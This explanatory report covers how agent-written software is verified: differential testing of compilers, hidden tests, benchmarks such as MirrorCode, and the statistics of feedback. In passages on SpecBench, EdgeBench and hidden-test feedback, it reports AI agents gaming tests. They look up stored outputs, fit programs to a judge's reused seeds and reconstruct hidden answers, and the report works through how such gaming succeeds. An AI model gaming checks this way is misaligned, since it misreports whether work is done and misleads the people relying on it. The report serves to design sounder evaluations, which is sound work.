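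The defect did not create the main result. Sion and April had excluded every test that failed on the reference program before they counted detections, so the defect could only have made the verifiers look worse. When they ran the excluded tests properly, the fresh verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on none.

IEEE's standard advises verifiers to test any tool they share with the developers, in case the tool hides errors in the software, though it exempts products with a long record of use. In this case, the same harness ran the builder's tests and the verifiers'. Running a known-correct program through it beforehand, on a test that needed arguments, would have revealed the defect.

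Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble if a release requires every test to pass. After the researchers corrected for the harness defect, the same-model verifier's tests still rejected the builder's correct program in eight of 15 runs. No program became faulty as a result, because the builder could refuse a change that contradicted the specification.

The count of false alarms also depends on the reference program. In two runs, the verifier's tests required the service to accept passwords made of characters that a computer cannot encode. The specification leaves this open, so a program that rejects them is also correct. But the reference program happened to accept them, so Sion and April's procedure counted those tests as valid.

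## An existing program as the judge of the new one

A verifier that writes tests from a specification has to work out every expected answer, and it will get some of them wrong. Finding the answers is easier if another program already does what the new one should do. Programmers call such a program a reference implementation and treat its output for any input as the right answer.

Differential testing means giving both programs the same input and treating any difference in their outputs as a possible fault. Suppose the shop's old website charges correctly for delivery, and an agent rewrites the delivery function with `total > 50` instead of `total >= 50`. A tester can run the old and new versions on every whole-pound total from £0 to £200. Their outputs differ only at £50, so the tester finds the fault without working out any fees.

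A reference program also makes fuzzing more useful because it provides an output to compare against for any input. If the Wisconsin researchers had compared the output of their rebuilt `less` with that of the original, instead of looking only for crashes and hangs, fuzzing might have exposed the options that did nothing.

### Random programs for testing compilers

Differential testing has long been used on compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a processor can run. If a compiler crashes, the programmer notices. In a miscompilation, the compiler finishes normally, but the translated program does something the rules of the language do not allow. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from GCC, one of the most widely used C compilers. A short function checked whether 1 is greater than 255, and the version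 of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux translated it into code that returned true.

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program does a long series of calculations and prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables. A tester translates the program with several compilers, runs each result and compares the checksums. The tester doesn't need to know the right checksum in advance. If two checksums differ, at least one of the compilers is wrong, and the checksum from a third compiler usually shows which.

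*Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a later tool of the same kind. YARPGen tracks the value of every variable while it writes a program, so it can also predict the right output without a second compiler.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues used Csmith to find more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. They concluded that a fixed set of tests is not enough to control a compiler's quality. Measuring coverage did little to reveal the problem, since adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own tests raised line coverage only from 75.1 to 75.6 percent.

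### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini works at Anthropic, and the agents all ran on its model Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. They had no internet access. Whenever an agent finished a task, a script started a new session, and the agent chose its next problem. It claimed the problem by adding a file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would work on it.

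The result, Claude's C Compiler (CCC), passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. It also compiled several databases, the game Doom, and a working version of Linux for three processor families.

The agents could easily divide up the test suites, with each taking a different failing test. But compiling Linux was effectively a single test, so every agent ran into the same fault, repaired it and overwrote the others' repairs. When Linux fails to start, it is also hard to tell which of its thousands of files the compiler has mistranslated.

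Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new harness compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the result worked, the fault was not in the files CCC had compiled. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. If each round halves the number of suspect files, finding one bad file among 4,096 takes 12 rounds (2^12 = 4,096). The agents could then work on faults in different files at the same time. Some pairs of files failed only when CCC had compiled both, so the harness also had to search for such pairs.

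Carlini lists these limitations:

- One step in starting Linux on x86 processors needs 16-bit code of at most 32 KB. CCC's version was over 60 KB, so it calls GCC for that step.
- CCC's own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had faults. The demonstration used GCC's.
- CCC builds many projects but not all, and cannot yet replace an ordinary compiler.
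- Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all of its optimisations off.
- The quality of its Rust code is reasonable but well below that of an expert.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini also warns that with autonomous agents "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

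Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, read CCC's source code soon after its release. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compares it to a competent textbook compiler that a strong undergraduate team might build, and considers that remarkable. But Lattner thought that several design choices suited the tests more than general use. The most serious concerned system headers, the files that tell a C program which functions the computer provides. Real headers are hard to process, and according to Lattner, CCC appeared not to read them and instead had the parts its tests needed written into its own code. Lattner expected the compiler to generalise poorly beyond its tests.

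### Eleven faults and two clean nights

Random programs can test that prediction, because the agents had not built CCC to handle them. In a user's report on GitHub, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen.

John Regehr, whose research group made both tools, then ran YARPGen and CCC in a loop. A random program can be very long, so whenever CCC miscompiled one, Regehr (2026) used another tool to cut it down to a few lines that still went wrong. The calculation in the example that Regehr prints comes down to this:

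```c
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b = a / (long)3;
```

The type `unsigned` holds whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295, so the value of `a` fits. Writing `(long)3` makes the 3 a 64-bit number, and C then requires the compiler to convert `a` to 64 bits without changing its value. Dividing `a` by 3 gives 1,119,164,001 with a remainder of 2, which C discards, so `b` is 1119164001. That fits in an `int`, which goes up to 2,147,483,647. The rest of the program combines `b` with a variable that starts at 0, which leaves the value unchanged, and prints the result. The only correct output is 1119164001, and CCC's translation printed something else.

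One of the faults in CCC fits the example well, though Regehr does not show the wrong output or say which fault caused it. Processors divide slowly, so compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. CCC had a shortcut that was valid only for values in the range of an `int`, and it wrongly treated many `unsigned` values as being in that range.

A common shortcut of this kind shows why the range matters. To divide x by 3, it multiplies x by 1,431,655,766 and then divides by 2^32, which a processor can do by shifting bits. The multiplier is slightly larger than 2^32/3, so before rounding down the result is too high by

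2x / (3 × 2^32)

For any positive `int`, this excess is less than a third, which is too small to change the whole-number part. For 3,357,492,005 it is about 0.52. The true quotient is about 1,119,164,001.67, so the shortcut gives about 1,119,164,002.19. The program would print 1119164002, which is one too high, and would not crash.

Another fault arose when CCC worked out in advance which branch of a program would run. It didn't account for the fact that converting a number to another type can change its value. For example, converting 256 to an 8-bit number gives 0, so the program could take the wrong branch.

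Regehr gave the shortened programs to OpenAI's agent Codex, with GCC and LLVM as references, and asked it to repair each fault and add a test for it. Judging by Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 faults concerned the size or sign of whole numbers. After the 11 repairs, Regehr tested CCC overnight on about 200,000 new YARPGen programs, and it miscompiled none. Another overnight test, on about 200,000 Csmith programs, also found no miscompilations.

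The clean Csmith run is the more convincing of the two, because Regehr had used only YARPGen to find the faults. If Codex had fitted its repairs only to the kind of code YARPGen writes, Csmith would probably have exposed this. By the 3/n bound, CCC's failure rate on new programs from either tool was probably below about one in 67,000.

That bound does not extend to C programs in general. The 2011 version of Csmith did not generate strings, floating-point numbers (which computers use for fractions) or functions that call themselves. The version of YARPGen that Regehr used generates no function calls inside its calculations and has only limited support for loops. Livinskii and colleagues note that every generator's biases eventually stop it from finding bugs, even though the compiler still has some. After Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more.

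Both tools also generate only valid programs, so they cannot show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that CCC accepted many programs that the C standard forbids, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole data structure or declare the same name twice. In SpecBench, the compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weakness. Shape of Code also found that CCC contained code for a standard optimisation but did not seem to perform it. Comparing outputs cannot reveal this, because an optimisation should not change a program's output.

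### A high failure rate from a few faults

These results can be read as showing that CCC was badly wrong. Anyone relying on it in February would have been using a compiler that silently mistranslated about one in seven of the Csmith programs. Regehr writes that for people who work on production compilers it "isn't even a useful prototype", and that its faults were too basic for any serious compiler to contain.

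The other reading is that CCC needed only 11 repairs to seem right, at least on the programs these tools can generate. Both readings can be true, because a few faults can cause many failures. A fault that affects one operation in 1,000 will affect about 14 percent of programs that perform 150 such operations (1 − 0.999^150). Almost any wrong value changes the checksum, so nearly all of those programs count as failures.

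The failure rate is the better guide to whether anyone should have used CCC at the time, but the number of repairs is better evidence of how the agents had built it. Regehr points out that the agents might have specialised the compiler so heavily for its tests that its design could not handle C in general. The C compiler in SpecBench that looked up stored outputs was like this, and no short list of repairs would have made it work. CCC evidently contained a real compiler. Regehr did not examine the quality of the repairs beyond whether they worked.

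Lattner's prediction was therefore partly right. The original compiler often failed on unfamiliar programs, but its arithmetic failures were easy to fix. The random programs mostly calculate and print a number, so they reveal little about the system headers that worried Lattner most.

A compiler with such basic faults could still build Linux because the agents had repaired every fault that stopped Linux from starting, and starting an operating system runs only part of its code. People also tend to write code in familiar ways, while random programs combine features that few programmers would put together. Yang and colleagues argue that such combinations still matter. Application developers independently reported at least eight of the bugs that Csmith had found.

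In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), Martin Rinard reports a similar pattern in Axon, a compiler that a coding agent built under human supervision and checked against a small set of benchmarks. Most random inputs exposed a defect or made Axon reject one of its own optimisations. A rejected optimisation is harmless, because Axon carries on without it. An agent fixed all these problems with a small number of repairs, and new random inputs exposed no others. Rinard concluded that the coding agent had left isolated mistakes in the compiler and had not fitted it to the benchmarks.

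### Another compiler, for $44

Agents can now build a C compiler for much less. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang et al., 2026) describes jcc, a C compiler written in August 2026 by agents running on the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash. A managing agent divided the work among other agents, then reviewed and tested each part before accepting it.

| | CCC | jcc |
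|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Time | Two weeks | 123.4 hours |
| Cost of the model | Just under $20,000 | $44.38 |
| Lines of Rust | About 100,000 | 219,676 |
| Largest program built in testing | Linux | SQLite, a small database |
| First recorded Csmith results | 14 of 101 programs miscompiled | 6 of 100 miscompiled, 29 not translated at all |
| Csmith results after repairs | None of about 200,000 new programs miscompiled | None of the same 100 miscompiled |

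The rate of 6 in 100 does not show that jcc started out better than CCC. The agents were still developing jcc when they first ran the Csmith programs, and the 29 programs it failed to translate could not produce wrong answers. Its faults also differed from CCC's. All six miscompilations involved bit-fields, which pack several small numbers into one, or similar tightly packed data.

After the repairs, jcc passed 93 of the 100 programs. The other seven timed out, but they also timed out when compiled with Clang, an established compiler. Random programs often run forever, so these timeouts don't indicate a fault in jcc.

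The main difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that Regehr tested CCC on new random programs after each repair, while Huang and colleagues used the same 100 programs throughout. Reusing them was a sensible way to check that later changes had not undone earlier repairs. But the agents had seen those programs fail and had edited the compiler until they passed, so the 100 had become visible tests and the 3/n bound does not apply to them. Running a few thousand new Csmith programs would have taken very little work and given much better evidence.

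### Comparing too few inputs or too little of the output

A reference program is useful only if testers compare it with the new program on inputs that reveal their differences. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) examined 11 systems that use language models to translate C programs into Rust. The original C program is a natural reference, and most of the systems had used it in some way to check their translations.

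Hassnain ran the original and translated programs on new inputs and compared all their outputs. Every system had released faulty translations. Of 160 defects in total, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. For 81 of those, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would expose the fault.

Some of the omissions from the tests were small. A system called Syzygy translated a file-compression program, and its makers tested the translation on a million random inputs, each at least ten characters long. The tests therefore never included an empty file, for which the original writes a short closing block and the translation writes nothing. In another system, VERT, part of the check could never reach the line that compares the two programs, so 21 faulty translations passed it without any comparison.

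Other checks examined too little of the output. RustMap translated bzip2, another compression program. Every file the translation compressed began with 5,000 stray zero bytes, so the ordinary bzip2 couldn't read it. The check missed the problem because it ran the files through a recovery tool for damaged files before trying to open them.

The true number of defects is probably higher. When Hassnain planted faults in the translations, the new comparisons caught between 20 and 91 percent of them, depending on the system. Of the 34 translation systems in a wider survey, only one had a check that had been tested on translations known to be wrong.

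### When the reference is wrong

Reference programs have bugs too, as the GCC example shows. In one library that Hassnain tested, the Rust translation behaved correctly where the original C did not. Hassnain still counted this as a defect, because the translation was supposed to do exactly what the original did. That makes sense when the goal is an exact replacement rather than a correct program.

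Huang and colleagues had agents rewrite part of MESA, a program that simulates stars, from Fortran into Rust. Some of the new results differed from the old ones by up to about three parts in 100 million because the Fortran code did some intermediate steps at lower precision. When those steps used full precision, the two versions agreed exactly. An agent told to reproduce every digit of the old results would have had to make the new program less precise.

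Using several references helps if they do not share the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs sometimes gave the same wrong output. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers do this in the Csmith experiments. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in different ways. Compilers written by AI may be less independent. Lattner argues that Claude learned from GCC and LLVM and effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. If CCC had inherited a fault from GCC, comparing the two would not reveal it. YARPGen is useful here because it predicts the right output itself, without relying on a compiler.

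The test harness, the software that makes the comparison, can also be wrong. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues had agents continue work on a different C compiler, written by agents running on the model GLM 5.2, and told them to reach a 100 percent pass rate. At the start, 275 of the 1,870 test programs compiled but failed when run. In 190 of those cases, the program was right and the harness had misread the end of the reference output. One group of agents eventually reached 100 percent, but only on the 1,820 tests left after they removed 50. They documented their reasons, such as that some tests were meant for a different processor.

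### When two different answers are both right

Two correct programs can give different outputs if the specification leaves something open. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which it sets no requirements. An example is adding 1 to the largest possible `int`. One compiler may produce a negative number and another may compile the code as if this never happens, and neither is wrong. The standard also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options, such as which function argument to evaluate first.

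Csmith and YARPGen are therefore carefully designed to generate programs with only one correct output. Shortening a program can easily remove this property. In one case, Regehr gave Codex a shortened program that had undefined behaviour, and Codex went badly wrong trying to fix a compiler bug that did not exist. Regehr noticed and discarded the work. Without a person watching, an agent could damage a correct compiler in this way.

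Some differences between the two programs' outputs are unimportant. Computers round fractions slightly at each step, so the order of a calculation can affect the last digit. In Python, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Testers usually allow a small tolerance, which has to be large enough to prevent false alarms from rounding but small enough to catch real faults.

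*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests XLA, its compiler for AI programs. XLA has nearly 200,000 test cases, but they still miss some silent miscompilations, where the compiled program gives wrong results without any error. Google's agents therefore generate new programs and compare the compiled programs' results with those of a simple reference evaluator. Some differences come from invalid test programs. For instance, a program may add up a list starting from 5 instead of 0, and a chip that splits the list into parts may then add the 5 once for each part, which XLA's rules permit. Other agents check each difference against those rules before anyone treats it as a bug. Cano and colleagues report that their testing methods together have led to fixes for more than 142 bugs.

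### Tasks with no predecessor

Differential testing works well for rebuilding, translating or speeding up existing software, as in MirrorCode, a benchmark that has agents recreate existing programs. It helps less when the new program is supposed to behave differently. If the shop makes delivery free from £40, the old and new versions should disagree on every total from £40 up to £50. The old program can still check every other total, but somebody has to work out the right answers for the new rule.

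Most new software has no predecessor. A team can have a second agent write a reference program from the same specification, but both agents may misread the specification in the same way, as the N-version experiments showed. Sometimes the reference can be much simpler than the program it checks. To check a fast database, for example, a tester can write a slow one that keeps everything in a plain list and searches it from the beginning each time. This program may be only a few dozen lines long, so a person can read all of it and check it against the specification.

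## Hidden tests and hidden reference programs

When Carlini's agents wrote their C compiler, they could run GCC on any file they liked. Open access to a reference program helps an agent find faults, but it also allows new shortcuts. If the shop asked an agent to rewrite its old delivery calculator and let it run the old one, the agent could deliver a program that only passes each order to the old calculator and returns its answer. That program would pass every test as long as the old calculator was still running.

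The shop can hide the tests, the old program's source code or the old program itself:

| What the agent cannot reach | What this prevents | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The tests | Storing the expected answers | Missing behaviour that no test examines |
| The reference's source code | Copying the code or translating it line by line | Running the reference to learn the right output for any input |
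| The reference itself | Looking up right outputs, or calling the reference from inside the new program | Misreading the specification |

Hidden tests exposed the SpecBench "compiler" that looked up stored outputs, because it had no entries for them. They would not have exposed a program that called a real compiler each time, so testers also have to remove the real compiler before running the tests. Neither measure helps if the agent can read the hidden files, and *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this has sometimes been possible.

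### Rebuilding programs without their source code

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, is a benchmark in which agents rebuild 25 existing programs, ranging from small Unix utilities to interpreters, compression programs and tools for biologists. The agent has no internet access, but it receives the program's documentation, some example tests and the original program. It can run the original with any options but cannot read its code, so it has to design the new program itself.

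Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI took some from the original projects' tests and from real-world data, and generated others with the help of language models. On average, 34 percent are hidden from the agent, which can run the rest as often as it likes while it works. When the agent finishes, Epoch AI copies its code to a separate environment that does not contain the original program, and compares what the new program prints, including error messages, with what the original printed. The text must match exactly, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. In one trial, Epoch AI told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded.

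*ProgramBench* (2026) uses a similar design. The agent has to work out what a program does by watching it run, whereas an ordinary benchmark for speeding up software gives the agent a program whose behaviour it must preserve.

MirrorCode's best-known result concerns gotree, a set of tools for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The test they failed covers an unusual case in a rarely used command that edits dates. Gotree therefore remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule, although Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect.

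Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark in June. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, solving 56 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32 percent. Every model could reliably rebuild small programs, but none solved any of the large ones, even though a single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Failed programs usually passed at least 90 percent of their tests, so the scores would be much higher if Epoch AI gave partial credit.

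The launch scores predate newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what agents can do now. They also aren't comparable with the scores on Epoch AI's current leaderboard, which leaves out the small programs. On the leaderboard, an agent has to rebuild each of 15 medium and large programs in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. It gets three attempts at each. Every attempt is limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens, so the 19-day run would have exceeded the time limit.

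### Programs the model may remember

MirrorCode hides the source code of its programs from the models, but the programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that the models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation does not explain most of the results but may have contributed.

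That conclusion seems reasonable, but the comparison doesn't rule out that memory helped. An agent might fail to rebuild a memorised program because the program is large, even if its memory helped it get further. A model might also remember how a program is organised without being able to recite its code, and a screen could miss this.

Recall can be a large problem on other tasks. The security company Endor Labs says in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* that it removed 63 solutions from its results because the model had recalled the original project's fix from training. Hidden tests could not have exposed these, since a correct fix passes whether the agent worked it out or remembered it.

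How much this matters depends on what the score is for. If a biologist only wants a working copy of gotree, it doesn't matter that the agent remembered parts of the original. But the score could badly mislead a shop that wants to know how well the same agent would rebuild its private stock system, because the agent has never seen that system's code.

### What 2,000 passes out of 2,001 show

One failure in 2,001 tests is a failure rate of 0.05 percent. If the tests were a random sample, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate would be about 0.24 percent (4.7/n for one failure, compared with 3/n for none). But the agent could run the visible tests repeatedly and fix whatever failed, so only the hidden tests resemble a fresh sample. Gotree has about 680 hidden tests if its share is close to the benchmark's average. The bound is then about 0.4 percent if the program passed them all, or 0.7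 percent if the failed test was hidden.

Those figures cover the whole program, but many people use only one or two commands, and the evidence for any single command is much weaker. If the hidden tests are spread evenly over 40 commands, each command has about 17. Passing all 17 gives an upper bound of about 16 percent on that command's failure rate (1 − 0.05^(1/17)). Test writers also tend to give the most obscure commands the least attention, and the one known fault is in an obscure command.

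The tests are not a random sample of real use. People and language models often write tests for unusual cases on purpose, so the failure rate in everyday work might be lower than in the tests. It might also be higher for someone whose files look nothing like the examples. Someone who has the original program can easily get better evidence by running both programs on many new inputs, as Regehr did with the C compiler.

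Hidden tests can also be too weak to detect a fault, since keeping them secret doesn't make them thorough. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 18 tasks in which agents reconstruct circuits by experimenting with their input and output pins. It applies mutation analysis to its hidden tests, which must reject deliberately broken versions of the circuits.

Circuits show why the check is needed, because their outputs depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Suppose a circuit counts button presses and should return to zero after 65,536 of them. A copy that keeps counting would give the same outputs in a million separate tests of 1,000 presses each. The hidden tests in ChiProgramBench compare the outputs at every tick of the circuit's clock, but even an exact comparison will miss a difference that appears only after a longer input sequence than any in the tests.

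### How feedback wears out hidden tests

In MirrorCode, the agent never learns the results of the hidden tests while it works. Ordinary projects are rarely so strict. A customer runs some private tests, reports that the program failed, and expects the agent to fix it and try again, so the agent learns something about the tests from each report.

Suppose 100 hidden tests ask whether particular orders qualify for a discount. The agent knows which orders the tests contain but not the right answers, which are all yes or no. How quickly it can pass without learning the rule for discounts depends on the feedback:

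- **The result of each test.** The agent first submits a program that always answers yes. The list of failures reveals every right answer, so the second submission can pass all 100 tests.
- **The number of tests passed.** The agent changes one answer at a time and watches whether the number goes up or down. It needs about 100 submissions.
- **Only whether all the tests passed.** The agent has to guess all 100 answers at once. There are 2^100 combinations, so it will almost certainly never succeed this way.

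The following calculation, which is original to this report, extends the 3/n bound to show how much evidence a pass still provides when the agent learns only whether each program passed or failed. It assumes that a customer draws n hidden tests at random from real use, and that the agent may submit up to k programs and stops at its first pass.

Until it stops, the agent hears only "fail". It never learns which tests failed, so its next program cannot depend on that. Its whole list of up to k programs is therefore settled before the customer draws the tests. (If the agent makes random choices, we can imagine that it made them all beforehand.)

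A program with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. The list contains at most k programs, so the chance that any program with a failure rate of p or more passes is at most k times as large. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

k × e^(−pn) = 0.05

p = (ln 20 + ln k)/n ≈ (3 + ln k)/n

With 100 hidden tests, the upper bound on the failure rate grows like this:

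| Submissions allowed | 95 percent bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 8,000 | 12% |

Twenty submissions double the bound, and the customer can bring it back to 3 percent by using 200 tests instead of 100. Beyond twenty submissions, the bound grows slowly. It holds however clever or dishonest the agent is, as long as the agent learns only whether each submission passed. An error message, or even the time the tests take to finish, could reveal more.

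If the agent learns the result of every test, the guarantee becomes very weak by the second submission. One submission to 100 tests can produce 2^100 patterns of passes and failures, and the agent could respond to each with a different program. For the second submission, k is therefore about 2^n, and solving 2^n × (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 51 percent. The bound rises to 76 percent for the third submission and 94 percent for the fifth.

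With a bound of 94 percent, passing the tests no longer shows whether an agent repaired real faults or did what the agent in the discount example did, which was to reach a perfect score in two submissions without knowing anything about discounts. The bound does not mean that the program is likely to be bad.

Statisticians face the same problem when they set aside data to check their conclusions and then use it more than once. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that choosing each new analysis based on earlier results "can easily lead to overfitting to the holdout set itself". They propose giving the analyst access to the held-out data only through an algorithm, which compares a result on the analyst's own data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the algorithm returns only the figure from the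 analyst's own data, which reveals very little about the held-out set. Otherwise, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added.

Dwork and colleagues also show that held-out data stays useful if a short message could describe everything the analyst has learned from it. The calculation for pass-or-fail feedback is a simple case of this, because the agent learns only how many attempts it took. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Blum and Hardt used a similar argument to design a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that stays accurate even when entrants submit many times.

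*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the technology company ByteDance, has agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. They can repeatedly submit their work to a hidden judge, which returns scores, verdicts or more detailed diagnoses, though some tasks make them wait between submissions. The agents' scores kept rising over the hours, so they made some use of the feedback. But Shao and colleagues note that while ByteDance was building the benchmark, agents reconstructed hidden targets from the judge's feedback and fitted their programs to random seeds that the judge reused.

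ByteDance separated the agent's workspace from the judge in response to problems like these. The judge also scores the work at regular intervals without the agent's knowledge. This shows how the work develops between submissions, but a program already fitted to the judge would score well in these checks too. *EdgeBench* plots the best score so far, which never falls, and some of any increase could come from submitting many times and keeping the luckiest result.

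A team that wants to give feedback can divide its hidden tests into two sets. The agent gets detailed results from one, and the team saves the other for a single check at the end. If the program fails that check and the agent sees why, the second set has become feedback too, so the team needs new tests for the next delivery. These are easy to make with a reference program.

### Hidden tests that demand too much

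A hidden test can also fail a correct program by requiring something nobody asked for. An agent can read an over-strict visible test and report the problem, but it has no way to learn what a hidden test requires.

One task in SWE-bench Verified is to fix a date selector in Django that crashed if someone submitted a very large year, month or day. The person who reported the problem asked only that it not crash, but the hidden test passes only if the selector returns the exact text "0-0-0". A programmer could reasonably have stopped the crash by returning whatever the user submitted, as the selector already did with other invalid dates, and that fix would fail the test.

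Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how common such tests are. They gave two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's specification and tests, but not the project's code or the developers' fix. Each model judged whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might write if they had read the specification but not the tests. It then scored the task from 1 (the tests check exactly what the specification describes) to 4 (the tests depend on how a developer wrote the fix). A task counted as over-strict if both models gave it at least 3.

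Aggarwal and Hu checked the models' judgment on 206 tasks whose status was already fairly clear. Together, the two models flagged 89 percent of the tasks that human reviewers had found over-strict and 4 percent of those that seemed fine. The models then flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, despite its earlier screening, and 35 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

The 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified solved 31 percent of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88 percent of the others. That would make sense if the tests were rejecting correct fixes, but the models might simply have flagged difficult tasks. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, removing only requirements that the specification left open. They accepted a new set of tests only if it met three conditions:

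1. The original faulty program still failed.
2. The developers' fix still passed.
3. Agents' patches that had passed the old tests still passed.

Of 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the fix but had not broken anything else, 1,331 (61 percent) passed the looser tests.

Some of these patches may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets more programs through. To estimate this effect, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen a requirement in 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests for these tasks, 29 percent passed the loosened ones. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the original tests had correctly rejected the patches that the researchers inspected, which fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

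In another comparison, the model did not see the judges' comments and could decline to change anything. It left all 79 unflagged tasks alone, but loosened the tests in 82 of the 108 flagged ones that had patches to recheck, and 49 percent of those patches then passed. This is weaker support than it looks, because the model, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the two judges and may have repeated its own opinion. Some of its new tests were also too loose. One would accept any complete file path containing the name of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, even if the path made no sense.

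The 61 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of rejected patches that were correct, but the difference from the unflagged tasks is large enough to suggest that many were. If all 1,331 were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks out of 500.

The tests in SWE-bench Verified thus accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, and 2,184 previously passing patches from 30 top agents then failed, or about 73 per agent. Aggarwal and Hu found up to 44 failed patches per agent that may have deserved to pass. The two studies may not have covered the same agents, but the two kinds of mistake clearly offset each other to some extent in an agent's total score. That doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular patch works.

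Over-strict hidden tests also favour agents that remember the original project. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent that returns "0-0-0" has guessed it, worked it out from the surrounding code or recalled it from training. A team that finds such a test can loosen it, or add the missing requirement to the specification if somebody needs that behaviour.

MirrorCode largely avoids the problem even though its tests are extremely strict. A rebuilt program fails if one word of an error message differs, but the agent can trigger the same error in the original program and read the message.

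## Scientific and data analyses whose checks all pass

An agent that rebuilds a program in MirrorCode can run the original to find out what the output should be. But someone who asks an agent to analyse data usually wants a number that nobody knows yet. If the shop asks how much its discount emails raise spending, answers of 4 percent and 9 percent look equally reasonable. Customers soon complain about a wrong delivery charge, but a wrong estimate can go into next year's budget without anyone noticing.

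Rerunning the analysis does not settle the matter either. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that data-analysis agents have no direct access to experiments. They can quickly try other ways of cleaning the data, other models and other statistical tests, but they cannot go back to the patients or cells the data describe.

### A cosmology solver and its reference

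Some scientific programs do have a reference to check against. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Boltzmann solver over a few days with little supervision. This kind of program predicts the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. It starts from a few parameters, such as the share of dark energy in the universe, and follows photons, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe. Cosmologists compare its predictions with observations to find which parameter values fit.

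The new solver also had to be differentiable, meaning it can calculate how each output changes with each parameter. This makes the search for the best fit much faster. Specialists had spent months or years on similar solvers with fewer features, and Mishra-Sharma is not a specialist in the field.

The agent used differential testing to compare its work with CLASS, an established solver. The target was agreement within 0.1 percent, because CLASS typically agrees that closely with CAMB, the other standard solver. Matching one of them much more closely would mean little when the two differ.

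One agent did most of the work in sequence because each stage of the calculation feeds the next, whereas a team wrote the C compiler. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier version of the account, gives the example of a subtle error in calculating how the early universe formed its first atoms, which can silently shift the later results.

For a while, the agent tested the solver at only one set of parameter values. The finished solver agreed with CLASS to within 1 percent on its main outputs, which fell short of the target accuracy. It does not match CLASS acceptably in every regime, and Mishra-Sharma does not consider it ready for production use.

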